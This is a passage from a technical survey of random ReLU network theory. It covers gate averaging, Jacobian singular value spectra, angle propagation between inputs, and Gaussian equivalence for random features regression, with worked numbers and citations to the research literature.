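The approximation also hides an effect that does not vanish with width. Take a unit with 100 inputs of equal size and Gaussian weights. If one weight is one standard deviation from zero, in the direction that helps the unit switch on, the probability that the gate is on rises from 0.50 to 0.54. This shift shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, but each of the $n$ weights has its own small effect on the gate. In the mean output of the unit, these effects add up to

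$$\sum_{j=1}^n \frac{s\,x_j^2}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lVert x\rVert} = \frac{s\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the weights. This is the same gap as before, 0.40 standard deviations of the pre-activation at every width, now traced to the individual weights.

Nitta's weights are also unusually small. He initialisation, the usual choice for ReLU networks, uses a variance of $2/n$. For $n = 100$, this gives a standard deviation of 0.14, while even initialisation keeps every weight within ±0.01. Nitta points out that the smaller range lies inside the usual one, but only about 6% of Gaussian He weights fall in it. If we draw the weights uniformly from the smaller range, each layer of 100 units reduces the mean squared length of the signal by a factor of 600.

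### What averaging the masks loses at one input

Even if the gates are independent masks, averaging over them discards most of the mean squared output. With random weights, the products $v_p$ of different paths are uncorrelated, so the mean squared output is a sum of one term per path. Each term contains the probability that its path is on, $2^{-H}$. Averaging replaces each path's gate with $2^{-H}$, so the term contains the square of that value, $4^{-H}$, instead. The averaged network therefore keeps a fraction $2^{-H}$ of the mean squared output. The rest is the variance over the masks, which Kawaguchi's loss leaves out. With three hidden layers, this variance is 7/8 of the total.

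Width made the variance small when many units contributed to the output with the same sign, but it does not do so here because at random weights the contributions mostly cancel.

Rescaling the averaged network restores the size of its output but does not make it resemble the ReLU network. If a ReLU network and a deep linear network have the same random weights and $H$ hidden layers, the correlation between their outputs is $2^{-H/2}$, which is 0.71 for one hidden layer, 0.50 for two and 0.35 for three. This is because, compared with a linear layer, each ReLU layer halves both the mean squared length of the ReLU network's hidden vector and its mean inner product with the linear network's hidden vector.

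The two models also differ in how much the length of the signal varies between random draws. Let $h$ be a vector of length 1 entering a Gaussian layer of width $n$. The entries of $Wh$ are independent Gaussians whatever the direction of $h$, so each layer multiplies the squared length by an independent random factor. To keep the mean of this factor at 1, the weights need variance $1/n$ without masks and $2/n$ with them. If the $G_i$ are standard normal variables and the $\xi_i$ are the masks, the factors are

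$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n G_i^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n 2\,\xi_i G_i^2 .$$

Since $\mathbb{E}[G^4] = 3$, each term in the first sum has variance 3 − 1 = 2. In the second, the mean of $(2\xi G^2)^2$ is 4 · ½ · 3 = 6, so the variance is 6 − 1 = 5. The factors therefore have variances $2/n$ and $5/n$. In a wide layer they are close to 1, so their logarithms have nearly the same variances, and the means of the logarithms are about minus half of these. Over $L$ layers the logarithms add up:

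| | Linear | Masked linear, or ReLU at one input |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the log squared length | $2L/n$ | $5L/n$ |
| Variance at width 100 and depth 50 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Median squared length there, when the mean is 1 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

At this depth, most ReLU networks shrink their input considerably, and a few with very large outputs keep the mean at 1.

The extra variance comes from paths that share a gate. When two pairs of paths meet at a unit, which happens with probability about $1/n$ in each layer, the Gaussian weights contribute a factor of 3. The shared gate contributes another factor of 2, because it is on with probability ½, whereas two independent gates would both be on with probability ¼. Giving each pair its own independent gate would therefore remove the factor of 2 and leave the linear result.

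Hanin and Nica prove a general version. If each mask is on with probability $p$, the squared length of the Jacobian applied to a fixed direction is approximately log-normal. With Gaussian weights, the variance of its logarithm is

$$\beta = \left(\frac3p - 1\right)\sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{n_\ell},$$

where $n_\ell$ is the width of layer $\ell$. For other symmetric weight distributions, the fourth moment adds a correction in the first layer only. With equal widths, $\beta$ depends on the ratio of depth to width, so a network of width 1,000 and depth 500 varies about as much as one of width 100 and depth 50.

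The order of limits matters too. If the width goes to infinity first, the log squared length tends to zero. If the depth goes to infinity at a fixed width, it falls without limit. (An exercise in Hanin's lectures gives $1/(4n)$ for the variance per linear layer of the log length, without the square. It should be $1/(2n)$, a quarter of $2/n$.)

How accurate linearisation in the parameters is at the start of training depends on the same ratio. According to Hanin, the relative change in the neural tangent kernel after one gradient step is proportional to $L/n$ times an exponential in $L/n$, so the kernel stays nearly constant only if the network is much wider than it is deep.

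### The singular values of the Jacobian

The Jacobian can stretch different directions by different amounts, so the length in one direction is not enough to describe its effect on the others. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. If they all equal 1, backpropagation through the network preserves the lengths of gradients and the angles between them, a property called dynamical isometry.

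If every weight matrix in a deep linear network is orthogonal, their product is also orthogonal, so all its singular values are 1 at any depth. A ReLU network can't have this property, because about half of the units in a wide layer are off. This makes about half of the Jacobian's singular values zero after just one layer, and the others have to be larger to keep the mean square at 1.

Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculate the full distribution of singular values for very wide networks. They write the Jacobian as $J = D_LW_L\cdots D_1W_1$ and use free probability, a theory of large matrices that do not commute. Let $m_k$ be the mean of the $k$-th powers of a matrix's eigenvalues. The S-transform packs these moments into one function:

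$$\mathcal M(z) = \sum_{k\geq1}\frac{m_k}{z^k}, \qquad S(z) = \frac{1+z}{z\,\mathcal M^{-1}(z)} ,$$

where $\mathcal M^{-1}$ is the inverse function of $\mathcal M$. If two matrices are free, the S-transform of their product is the product of their S-transforms. The S-transform of $JJ^\top$, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of $J$, is then a product with one factor for each weight and gate matrix.

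For a ReLU, half of the eigenvalues of $D_\ell$ are 0 and half are 1, which gives $(z+1)/(z+\tfrac12)$. An orthogonal matrix scaled by $\sqrt2$ contributes ½. Together,

$$S_{JJ^\top}(z) = \left(\frac{z+1}{2z+1}\right)^L, \qquad \mathcal M^{-1}(z) = \frac{1+z}{z}\left(\frac{2z+1}{z+1}\right)^L = \frac1z + (L+1) + \cdots$$

In general, this expansion starts with $m_1/z + m_2/m_1$. The squared singular values therefore have mean 1, mean square $L+1$ and variance $L$. The other cases work the same way:

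| Network and weights | Variance of the squared singular values | Largest squared singular value for large $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, orthogonal | 0 | 1 |
| Linear, Gaussian | $L$ | about $eL$ |
| ReLU, orthogonal | $L$ | about $eL$ |
| ReLU, Gaussian | $2L$ | about $2eL$ |

At depth 50, a ReLU network with orthogonal weights stretches some directions by a factor of almost 12. Adding ReLUs to an orthogonal linear network therefore increases the largest stretch about as much as replacing its weights with Gaussian ones. Here the stretch varies between directions within one very wide network, whereas the log-normal result describes how the stretch in one direction varies between random draws.

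The spectra matched simulations at width 1,000. Pennington and colleagues also trained networks with 200 layers of 400 units on CIFAR-10. Tanh networks with small orthogonal weights learned several orders of magnitude faster than ReLU networks. Small pre-activations make a tanh network nearly linear and so bring it close to isometry, but they do not help a ReLU network. The networks in the experiment lacked the skip connections that many deep networks use, so the result does not show that tanh is better in general.

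### Gates and weights become free

The calculation assumes that the gate and weight matrices are asymptotically free. This means that, in the limit of large matrices, a product that alternates between polynomials in the gate matrices and polynomials in the weight matrices has mean eigenvalue zero whenever each polynomial does. Large independent random matrices often satisfy this condition, but $D_\ell$ is a function of $W_\ell$.

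For ReLU networks, the sign-flip argument removes the difficulty. At one input, $J^\top J$ has the same distribution as in a network with independent masks, so the standard theorems about independent matrices apply. The argument also covers random orthogonal matrices, because reversing the signs of their rows or columns doesn't change their distribution.

Freeness is harder to prove for other activation functions. Collins and Hayase (2021), in *Asymptotic Freeness of Layerwise Jacobians Caused by Invariance of Multilayer Perceptron*, prove it for random orthogonal weights and a broad class of activation functions that includes the ReLU. They rotate the weights in ways that leave the hidden vectors unchanged. After a change of basis, only one row or column of each weight matrix still depends on the gates, and its effect disappears as the width grows. They call earlier work's assumption that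 the forward and backward passes are fully independent "not rigorously true", but freeness is a weaker property and is enough to determine the spectrum.

*On Random Matrices Arising in Deep Neural Networks. Gaussian Case* (2020) analyses the Jacobian of networks with Gaussian weights. Its sequel, *On Random Matrices Arising in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), extends the analysis to independent weights with other distributions. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) establishes freeness for general architectures.

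Dadoun and colleagues also go beyond independent Gaussian weights. They prove that, at fixed depth and large width, the largest singular value is the same for suitably rescaled sparse matrices and for Gaussian matrices with very weak correlations. But their theorem assumes that each gate is an independent fair coin flip. For independent symmetric weights, this assumption is exact at one input. With correlated weights, it is an approximation, because reversing the signs of one row can change the weights' joint distribution.

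### Two inputs

A unit uses the same weights for every input, so its gates for different inputs are not independent. In the small network, the first unit has pre-activation 1 at (2, 1) and −2 at (1, 3). Reversing the signs of its incoming weights gives −1 and 2, so the unit is on for exactly one of the two inputs either way. The second unit has pre-activations 4 and 7, so it is on for both inputs, or off for both if the signs are reversed.

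With Gaussian weights, the probability that a unit's gates for two inputs disagree depends on the angle $\theta$ between the inputs. The gates depend only on the weight vector's projection onto the plane of the two inputs, and the direction of that projection is uniform. The unit is on for an input when this direction is within 90 degrees of the input. The directions that turn the unit on for both inputs span an angle of $\pi - \theta$, so both gates are on with probability $(\pi-\theta)/(2\pi)$, and they disagree with probability $\theta/\pi$. The inputs (2, 1) and (1, 3) are 45 degrees apart, so their gates disagree a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for independent gates.

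We can use the same picture to calculate how similar the two hidden vectors are. Let both inputs have length 1 and let the part of the weight vector in the plane have length $r$ and angle $\varphi$ from the first input. The pre-activations are $r\cos\varphi$ and $r\cos(\varphi-\theta)$. For standard normal weights, the mean of $r^2$ is 2, so the mean product of the two ReLU outputs is

$$\frac{2}{2\pi}\int_{\theta-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\varphi\,\cos(\varphi-\theta)\,d\varphi = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{2\pi} .$$

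The mean square of one ReLU output is ½. In a very wide layer, averages over units are close to these means, so the cosine between the hidden vectors changes from $c = \cos\theta$ to

$$c' = \frac{(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi} + \frac{\sin\theta}{\pi} .$$

The first term is the similarity we would get if the gates were on together with the right probability but were independent of the pre-activations. The second term comes from the gates' dependence on the pre-activations. It is zero when the inputs are identical, which is why random masks can be exact for one input. For orthogonal inputs the first term is zero, so the whole similarity of $1/\pi$ comes from the second.

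No choice of random masks in a linear network reproduces this. If both inputs share the same masks, the cosine stays at $c$ in the limit of large width. If they have independent masks, it falls to $c/2$. Starting from orthogonal inputs, both give zero at every layer, but a wide ReLU network makes the inputs more and more alike:

| Hidden layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine in a wide random ReLU network | 0 | 0.318 | 0.494 | 0.605 | 0.87 |
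| Cosine in a wide random linear network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cosine between two examples after a layer is also a non-linear function of their cosine before it. A Hermite expansion splits this function into a linear part and higher powers. Gate averaging keeps only a linear relation, so it misrepresents how similar two examples are in an untrained network, even when every gate is on exactly half the time.

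In the infinite-width limit, the angle between two inputs shrinks like $1/\ell$ with the layer number $\ell$. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, show that networks of finite width behave differently. For small angles and wide layers, they find

$$\frac{\sin\theta_{\ell+1}}{\sin\theta_\ell} \approx \exp\Big(-\frac{\theta_\ell}{3\pi} - \frac1n\Big) .$$

The first term in the exponent comes from the infinite-width map and fades as the angle gets smaller, but the $1/n$ term stays constant, so the angle eventually shrinks exponentially. Random variation adds about $8/n$ per layer to the variance of $\ln\sin^2\theta$. In 5,000 simulated networks of width 256 with an initial angle of 0.1 radians, this theory matched the distribution of angles after 30 layers, whereas the infinite-width rule gives no spread.

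Gaussian linear networks of finite width $n$ also align their inputs, but the average of $\ln\sin^2\theta$ falls by only about $1/n$ per layer, compared with at least $2/n$ for small angles in a ReLU network. If two inputs start orthogonal, the cosine of the angle between them is equally likely to become positive or negative in a linear network, whereas in a ReLU network it can't be negative after the first layer because all the hidden outputs are at least zero.

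Jakub and Nica also tested whether the initial angle predicts accuracy after training. They trained 45 architectures ten times each on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with one pass through the data. Architectures with a smaller predicted final angle between orthogonal inputs tended to have lower test accuracy. They suggest using the formula to screen out bad architectures before training. But the tested architectures also differed in depth and width, so the result does not establish that the small angle lowered the accuracy.

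## Replacing a non-linear layer by a linear layer plus Gaussian noise

Gate averaging keeps half of each pre-activation and discards the rest of the ReLU's output. Another approach also approximates the layer by a linear map, but adds a constant and Gaussian noise to preserve the outputs' mean and, in high dimensions, their covariance. This model gives the exact limiting training and test errors of some non-linear networks, including ReLU networks. The theory assumes that the inputs have little structure and, in most versions, that training changes only the last layer.

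### Random features and the proportional regime

Most of the results concern the random features model, a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay random:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^N a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x) .$$

Here $N$ is the number of hidden units, $d$ is the number of input coordinates, and $n$ is the number of training examples. Training adjusts only the $a_j$, so the model is linear in its trainable parameters but non-linear in the input.

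Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, fit the $a_j$ by ridge regression in the proportional regime, where $d$, $N$ and $n$ tend to infinity while $N/d$ and $n/d$ approach constants. A network with 1,000 inputs, 2,000 hidden units and 3,000 examples then represents all larger networks with $N/d = 2$ and $n/d = 3$.

### The Hermite coefficients of the ReLU

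Suppose the weight vectors $w_j$ are fixed and have length 1, and the coordinates of the input $x$ are independent standard normal variables. Then each pre-activation $t = w_j\cdot x$ is also standard normal.

A Hermite expansion writes a function of $t$ as a sum of the polynomials $1$, $t$, $(t^2-1)/\sqrt2$ and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another when $t$ is standard normal. The coefficient of each polynomial is the mean of its product with the function. For the ReLU, the first two are

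$$\mu_0 = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(t)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399, \qquad \mu_1 = \mathbb{E}[t\,\sigma(t)] = \frac12 .$$

The mean square of the output is ½, so the higher polynomials together have variance

$$\mu_\star^2 = \frac12 - \mu_0^2 - \mu_1^2 \approx 0.091 ,$$

of which the quadratic one contributes 0.080.

The ReLU also has a simple exact decomposition, $\max(0,t) = t/2 + |t|/2$. The first part is linear. The second has mean 0.399 and variance 0.091, and it is uncorrelated with $t$ even though $t$ determines it completely. The Gaussian replacement treats its variation as independent noise:

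$$\sigma(Wx) \;\longrightarrow\; 0.399\,\mathbf 1 + 0.5\,Wx + 0.301\,z .$$

The rows of $W$ are the weight vectors, $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, and $z$ contains $N$ independent standard normal variables, redrawn for each example.

A linear function plus Gaussian noise approximates a single ReLU unit poorly. At $t = -2$ the ReLU outputs 0, while the replacement outputs −0.60 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.30. The replacement can only work for quantities that combine many units.

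Mei and Montanari explain why it is plausible to treat the noise as independent across units. The non-linear remainders of two units have a correlation of about $(w_j\cdot w_k)^2$, which is of order $1/d$ for random weights. For ReLUs with 100 inputs, the average correlation is about 0.9%. The approximation fails for two units with exactly opposite weights. Their remainders are identical because both units have the same $|t|$. The remainders therefore cancel in the difference $\max(0,t) - \max(0,-t) = t$, whereas independent noise would not. Random weight vectors in high dimensions practically never form such pairs.

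### The slope is the probability that a gate is on

Stein's lemma connects this replacement to gate averaging. For a standard normal $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}[t\,\sigma(t)] = \mathbb{E}[\sigma'(t)] .$$

This follows from integration by parts, because the derivative of the normal density is $-t$ times the density. The derivative of a ReLU is its gate, so the slope $\mu_1$ equals the probability that the gate is on. This also holds with a bias. For example, a unit with bias −1 is on with probability 0.16, so its slope is also 0.16.

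Gate averaging therefore gives the slope of the best linear approximation when the pre-activations are Gaussian. The probability here comes from varying the input with the weights fixed, whereas Kawaguchi's assumption holds both fixed. Gate averaging also leaves out the constant, which is the gap of 0.40 found earlier, and the noise, which makes up 27% of the variance of a ReLU's output.

The noise has a large effect on regression. Suppose the target is $\beta\cdot x$, with $\beta$ of length 1 and no label noise. If the $a_j$ sum to zero, so that the constant cancels, the Gaussian model has test error

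$$\lVert \beta - \tfrac12 W^\top a\rVert^2 + 0.091\,\lVert a\rVert^2 .$$

Without the noise term, $d$ hidden units would be enough to reproduce the target exactly. With it, large weights are costly, and even unlimited data leave some error $r$, which is 0.45 for $N = d$ and 0.14 for $N = 3d$. With limited data and a vanishing ridge penalty, the model is ordinary least squares as long as $N < n$. The part of the target that the features cannot explain acts as label noise of variance $r$, and the limiting test error is $r/(1 - N/n)$. For $n = 3d$ this gives the following errors, where the last row comes from Mei and Montanari's formula for very wide networks:

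| Hidden units per input, $N/d$ | Test error with the slope only | Test error with the slope, constant and noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 2.7 | 0 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 0 | Infinite |
| Very large | 0 | 0.03 |

As $N$ grows, the error falls, rises to a peak at $N = n$ and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Mei and Montanari simulated ReLU features with $n = 3d$ and no label noise, and the measured errors agreed closely with their theory. The linear term alone cannot produce this peak, because the vectors $Wx$ span at most $d$ dimensions and so cannot fit $3d$ arbitrary labels, however many hidden units there are. The noise gives the features $N$ dimensions, which is enough to fit any labels once $N$ reaches $n$.

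Mei and Montanari also add a random non-linear part to the target. The entire variance of this part remains in the test error, even when $N/d$ becomes very large. In the proportional regime, a ReLU layer with random weights can therefore learn only the linear part of such a target, although its units are non-linear.

### Taylor and Hermite linearisation

The slope of ½ is chosen to match the ReLU's covariance with its Gaussian input, not its derivative at a point. Liao and Mahoney use tanh to illustrate the difference. They project a random vector, whose $d$ coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$, onto a fixed direction. For large $d$ the projection is close to zero, so a Taylor expansion applies and tanh is nearly a line of slope 1. If we multiply the projection by $\sqrt d$, it becomes standard normal and no single tangent is accurate. The Hermite expansion then gives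 a line of slope 0.606, which has the same mean as tanh and the same covariance with the input. Its values still differ from those of tanh. At $t = 2$ the line gives 1.21, while tanh gives 0.96.

The remainder accounts for about 7% of the variance of tanh at this scale, and this share approaches zero as the inputs shrink. For a ReLU, the share is 27% at every scale.

The Hermite coefficients also determine how similar two examples look to a random layer. For two inputs of length 1 and random standard normal weights, the mean product of a unit's two outputs depends only on the cosine $c$ between the inputs. The formula from the previous section expands to

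$$0.159 + 0.25\,c + 0.080\,c^2 + \cdots ,$$

where the coefficients are the squares $\mu_0^2$, $\mu_1^2$ and $\mu_2^2$. Let $K$ be the $n\times n$ matrix of these mean products, called the kernel matrix, and let the columns of $X$ be the inputs. If the inputs are independent and uniform on the unit sphere, their cosines are of order $1/\sqrt d$. Liao and Mahoney's Theorem 7 then replaces $K$ by

$$\tilde K = \mu_0^2\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top + \mu_1^2\,X^\top X + \frac{\mu_2^2}{d}\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top + \mu_\star^2 I .$$

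Only the mean of $c^2$, which is $1/d$, matters in the quadratic term, and the cubic and higher terms are too small to matter. $\mu_\star^2 I$ corresponds to the noise, since independent noise adds only to each example's similarity with itself. The ones matrix adds a single large eigenvalue. Nearly all the other eigenvalues are 0.25 times an eigenvalue of $X^\top X$, plus 0.091. A different activation function would change these two numbers but not the shape of the spectrum.

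The theorem assumes that the inputs are almost orthogonal. For two inputs with a cosine of 0.9, the exact mean product is 0.455, but the constant and linear terms add up to 0.384.

### Closed equations for the errors

Ridge regression has an explicit solution, so its errors reduce to properties of one random matrix. Let $\Phi$ be the $N\times n$ matrix of hidden outputs, $y$ the vector of targets and $\gamma$ the ridge penalty. The matrix

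$$Q = \Big(\tfrac1n\Phi^\top\Phi + \gamma I\Big)^{-1}$$

is called a resolvent. The errors on the training examples are the entries of $\gamma Qy$, so the training error is $\tfrac{\gamma^2}{n}\,y^\top Q^2y$.

$Q$ depends on the random weights, but for large networks a fixed matrix $\tilde Q$ gives nearly the same values of quantities such as $y^\top Qy$. Liao and Mahoney call it a deterministic equivalent. For a ReLU or any other Lipschitz activation function, it is

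$$\tilde Q = \Big(\frac Nn\,\frac{K}{1+\delta} + \gamma I\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \delta = \frac1n\operatorname{tr}(K\tilde Q) .$$

The number $\delta$ corrects for the limited number of hidden units, and it tends to zero when $N$ is much larger than $n$. To see where it comes from, remove one hidden unit from the network. If $\varphi$ contains that unit's outputs on the $n$ examples and $Q_-$ is the resolvent without the unit, the Sherman–Morrison formula gives

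$$Q\varphi = \frac{Q_-\varphi}{1 + \frac1n\varphi^\top Q_-\varphi} .$$

Since $\varphi$ is independent of $Q_-$, the quadratic form in the denominator combines many random terms and hardly fluctuates, so it is close to the same number $\delta$ for every unit. Substituting $\delta$ for each quadratic form leaves one equation with one unknown. The test error follows from similar formulas, which also involve the kernel between training and test examples.

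Liao and Mahoney compared these formulas with ReLU networks on 1,024 training and 1,024 test images of the MNIST digits 1 and 2. They used Gaussian first-layer weights and varied the number of hidden units at ridge penalties of $10^{-1}$ and $10^{-5}$, averaging over 30 runs. They plot the comparison but give no numerical measure of the discrepancy. The theory in this experiment uses the actual kernel matrix of the fixed images, so the experiment tests the averaging over random weights but not whether $\tilde K$ is a good replacement for the kernel of real images.

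With unstructured inputs, we can go further and replace $K$ as well. Mei and Montanari obtain two equations, which in real variables are

$$t_1 = \frac{N/d}{u + t_2 + \frac{\zeta^2t_2}{1+\zeta^2t_1t_2}}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{n/d}{u + t_1 + \frac{\zeta^2t_1}{1+\zeta^2t_1t_2}} .$$

Here $\zeta^2 = \mu_1^2/\mu_\star^2$, which is about 2.75 for the ReLU, and $u^2 = \frac Nd\,\frac nd\,\frac{\lambda}{\mu_\star^2}$ for a penalty of $\frac{N\lambda}{d}\lVert a\rVert^2$. The training and test errors are explicit functions of the solution.

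For example, suppose we have 100 inputs, 300 training examples, a linear target of variance 1, label noise of variance 0.5 and $\lambda = 0.001$. The training loss, including the penalty, is 0.64 with 100 hidden units, 0.09 with 300 and 0.02 with 3,000. We can check the first number by hand. The features leave 0.45 of the target's variance unexplained, and the noise adds 0.5. Fitting 100 weights to 300 examples removes a third of the total, which leaves 0.63.

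### How the equivalence was proved

Gaussian equivalence is the claim that replacing the features with Gaussian ones of the same mean and covariance leaves the training and test errors unchanged in the limit. In *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) specify that the Gaussian features must also have the same covariance as the original features with the signal that generates the labels, because otherwise the model could not learn anything from them.

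The idea first appeared in work on the spectra of random kernel matrices. Mei and Montanari cite earlier studies, including one by Pennington and Worah in 2017, that used the same intuition about the non-linear remainder. The spectrum alone does not determine the test error, which also depends on how the eigenvectors relate to the target.

Mei and Montanari then calculated the test error for ridge regression and found that the Gaussian model has exactly the same limit. They assume that:

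- the inputs and the weight vectors are uniform on spheres;
- the ridge penalty stays positive as the dimensions grow;
- the target is linear, or linear plus an isotropic Gaussian process;
- the activation function and its derivative grow at most exponentially, and $\mu_0$, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_\star$ are all non-zero.

The ReLU meets these conditions, so for ridge regression the replacement is a theorem about ReLU features and not only an approximation.

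Other losses, such as the logistic loss, have no explicit solution. To help analyse them, Goldt and colleagues proved a central limit theorem. If the output weights are fixed and none is too large, the network's output and the teacher's signal are jointly almost Gaussian. But trained output weights depend on the features, so they are not fixed as the theorem requires.

Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, dealt with this dependence by replacing the non-linear features of the $n$ training examples with Gaussian features, one example at a time. To compare the minimum of the training loss before and after one swap, they train without the affected example. The resulting output weights are independent of both its old and its new features. Adding the example back changes the minimum by an amount that depends, to a good approximation, only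 on its label and on the output these weights give for it. By the central limit theorem, that output has nearly the same distribution for both kinds of features.

Up to logarithmic factors, each swap changes the expected loss per hidden unit by at most $N^{-3/2}$. There are about as many swaps as hidden units, so the total change is at most about $N^{-1/2}$, which tends to zero.

The Gaussian approximation depends on leaving the example out of training. Hu and Lu plot the outputs of fully trained models on their own training examples, and these are visibly non-Gaussian, especially with weak regularisation. To get the test error from the training loss, they add two small terms to the loss and measure how its minimum changes. These changes give the variance of the trained output and its covariance with the teacher's signal, which together determine the test error.

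The proof needs Gaussian inputs and first-layer weights, a smooth convex loss and a strongly convex regulariser. The activation function must be odd ($\sigma(-t) = -\sigma(t)$) and have three bounded derivatives. The ReLU is neither odd nor smooth. Hu and Lu regard oddness as a limitation of their method and expect the result to hold more generally. In their simulation of ridge regression with ReLU features, the errors of the two models were already very close with 200 inputs and 600 examples.

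According to Wen and colleagues, later work by Montanari and Saeed extended the equivalence to a wider range of features, including some neural tangent models. They also show that it can fail when $N$ and $n$ grow like $d^2$.

### Several layers

Liao and Mahoney extend their kernel theorem to deep networks with random weights and very wide layers. Each entry of a layer's conjugate kernel is the product of a neuron's outputs on two examples, averaged over the random weights. Their Theorem 8 assumes that every activation function has $\mu_0 = 0$ and a mean square of 1. Each layer then multiplies the coefficient of $X^\top X$ by $\mu_1^2$, and the coefficient of the identity matrix grows to keep the diagonal at 1.

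A plain ReLU violates the condition $\mu_0 = 0$. We can satisfy it by subtracting 0.399 from the output and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.584. Each layer then keeps 73% of the linear coefficient, so only 4.5% remains after ten layers. The kernel approaches the identity, so the network makes all inputs orthogonal. Without the centring, a random ReLU network instead makes its inputs more and more alike, as we saw earlier.

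We can still linearise the kernel of a plain ReLU network if we expand it around the typical cosine in each layer instead of around zero. If the hidden vectors of two inputs are at angle $\theta$, the slope of the next layer's cosine with respect to the current one is $1 - \theta/\pi$, which is the probability that a unit active for one input is also active for the other. For unstructured inputs, the slopes of the first three layers are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.66, so these layers shrink a small difference in the original cosine to 20% of its size. If the gates for the two inputs were independent, every slope would be 0.50 and only 12.5% of the difference would remain.

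These kernels describe untrained layers. Schröder and colleagues and Bosch and colleagues studied deep random features, where several random layers precede a trained output layer. Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025), in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*, studied a network that learns the weights of every layer. A teacher network with random Gaussian weights labels random Gaussian inputs. The student is given the teacher's architecture and weight distribution. It averages the network's output over all possible weights, weighted by their posterior probability given the data, which minimises the expected squared error.

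Camilli and colleagues prove that removing the last hidden layer hardly changes how much information the data contain about the teacher, provided that we rescale the signal and add noise. Their proof gradually turns down the non-linear layer while turning up its linear replacement. If $s_\ell$ is the mean square of the outputs of layer $\ell$, with $s_0 = 1$, and $Z$ is standard normal, the layer has

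$$\text{slope } \rho_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'(Z\sqrt{s_{\ell-1}})\big], \qquad \text{noise variance } s_\ell - s_{\ell-1}\rho_\ell^2 .$$

The linear layer's slope is again the mean derivative, as in Stein's lemma. Replacing the layers in turn leaves a generalised linear model, which applies a fixed output function to a linear function of the input plus noise. For a network with three hidden layers and sine activations, the slopes are 0.61, 0.81 and 0.87. Before the output function is applied, the network reduces to 0.42 times a random linear function of the input, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.20.

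The error in this replacement is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac nm} + \frac nm\right),$$

where $m$ is the smallest of the input dimension and the layer widths. It tends to zero if $n$ grows more slowly than $m^{3/2}$, which goes somewhat beyond the proportional regime. With 10,000 units in every layer, $m^{3/2}$ is a million, whereas a single weight matrix has 100 million entries. With so few examples per weight, even the optimal student cannot learn the non-linear part of the teacher, so that part acts as noise. Camilli and colleagues conclude that deep networks need much more data to escape this reduction.

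The theorem requires an odd activation function with two bounded derivatives, so it does not cover the ReLU. It also compares a deep student learning from a deep teacher to a linear student learning from a linear teacher with added noise. Their optimal test errors agree in the limit, but the theorem does not give the error of a linear model trained on the deep teacher's data.

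## Where the Gaussian replacement predicts the wrong error

Gaussian equivalence predicts the correct error for random ReLU features if the inputs have no structure and the width $N$ and sample size $n$ grow in proportion to the input dimension $d$. With more data or clustered inputs, it can predict the wrong error even though the hidden weights are still random.

### What random features learn at each sample size

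In the proportional regime, random features learn only the linear part of Mei and Montanari's random targets. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, proved that the same limit holds for any fixed target if the inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere. Let $f_{\leq1}$ be the best linear approximation to the target $f$, including a constant, and let $f_{>1}$ be the rest. If $N$ stays below $d^{2-\delta}$ for some fixed $\delta > 0$, the lowest test error that random features can reach is approximately

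$$R(f) \approx R(f_{\leq 1}) + \lVert f_{>1}\rVert^2 ,$$

even with unlimited data. The first term is the error on the linear part alone, which vanishes if $N$ grows faster than $d$. The second is the entire variance of the non-linear part. More generally, a width between $d^\ell$ and $d^{\ell+1}$ allows random features to fit polynomials of degree $\ell$ and nothing beyond them.

The sample size imposes the same limits on infinitely wide networks. With a ridge penalty, the fitted function is a weighted sum of $n$ terms, each depending on the inner product of the new input with one training input. The training inputs take the place of the random weight vectors, so the same proof works with $n$ instead of $N$.

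Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate the limit with a purely quadratic target,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i\leq d/2} x_i^2 \;-\sum_{i>d/2} x_i^2 .$$

The target's best linear approximation is zero. The target belongs to a space of quadratic functions with $d(d+1)/2 - 1$ dimensions, or 5,049 for $d = 100$, while $N$ hidden units span at most $N$ dimensions. Since the random weights favour no direction, the hidden units capture on average at most a fraction $N/5049$ of the target's variance, which is 2% for 100 units and 20% for 1,000.

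In simulations with $d$ between 20 and 100, random features fitted by least squares did no better on this target than a constant prediction. Infinitely wide networks can learn it by ridge regression when $n$ is well above $d^2$, but cubic targets require more than about $d^3$ examples. For $d = 100$, these thresholds are on the order of 10,000 and a million.

The simulations used a shifted ReLU, $\max(0, t - 0.5)$, because linear combinations of plain ReLU units without biases cannot learn an odd cubic target like $x_1^3 - 3x_1$, however many units or training examples there are. The plain ReLU equals $t/2 + |t|/2$, so any such combination is a linear function plus an even one.

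Even a single ReLU unit is hard to fit with random features. They leave 27% of its variance unexplained at widths between $d$ and $d^2$, and 3% between $d^2$ and $d^3$, although a network with one hidden unit can represent the unit exactly.

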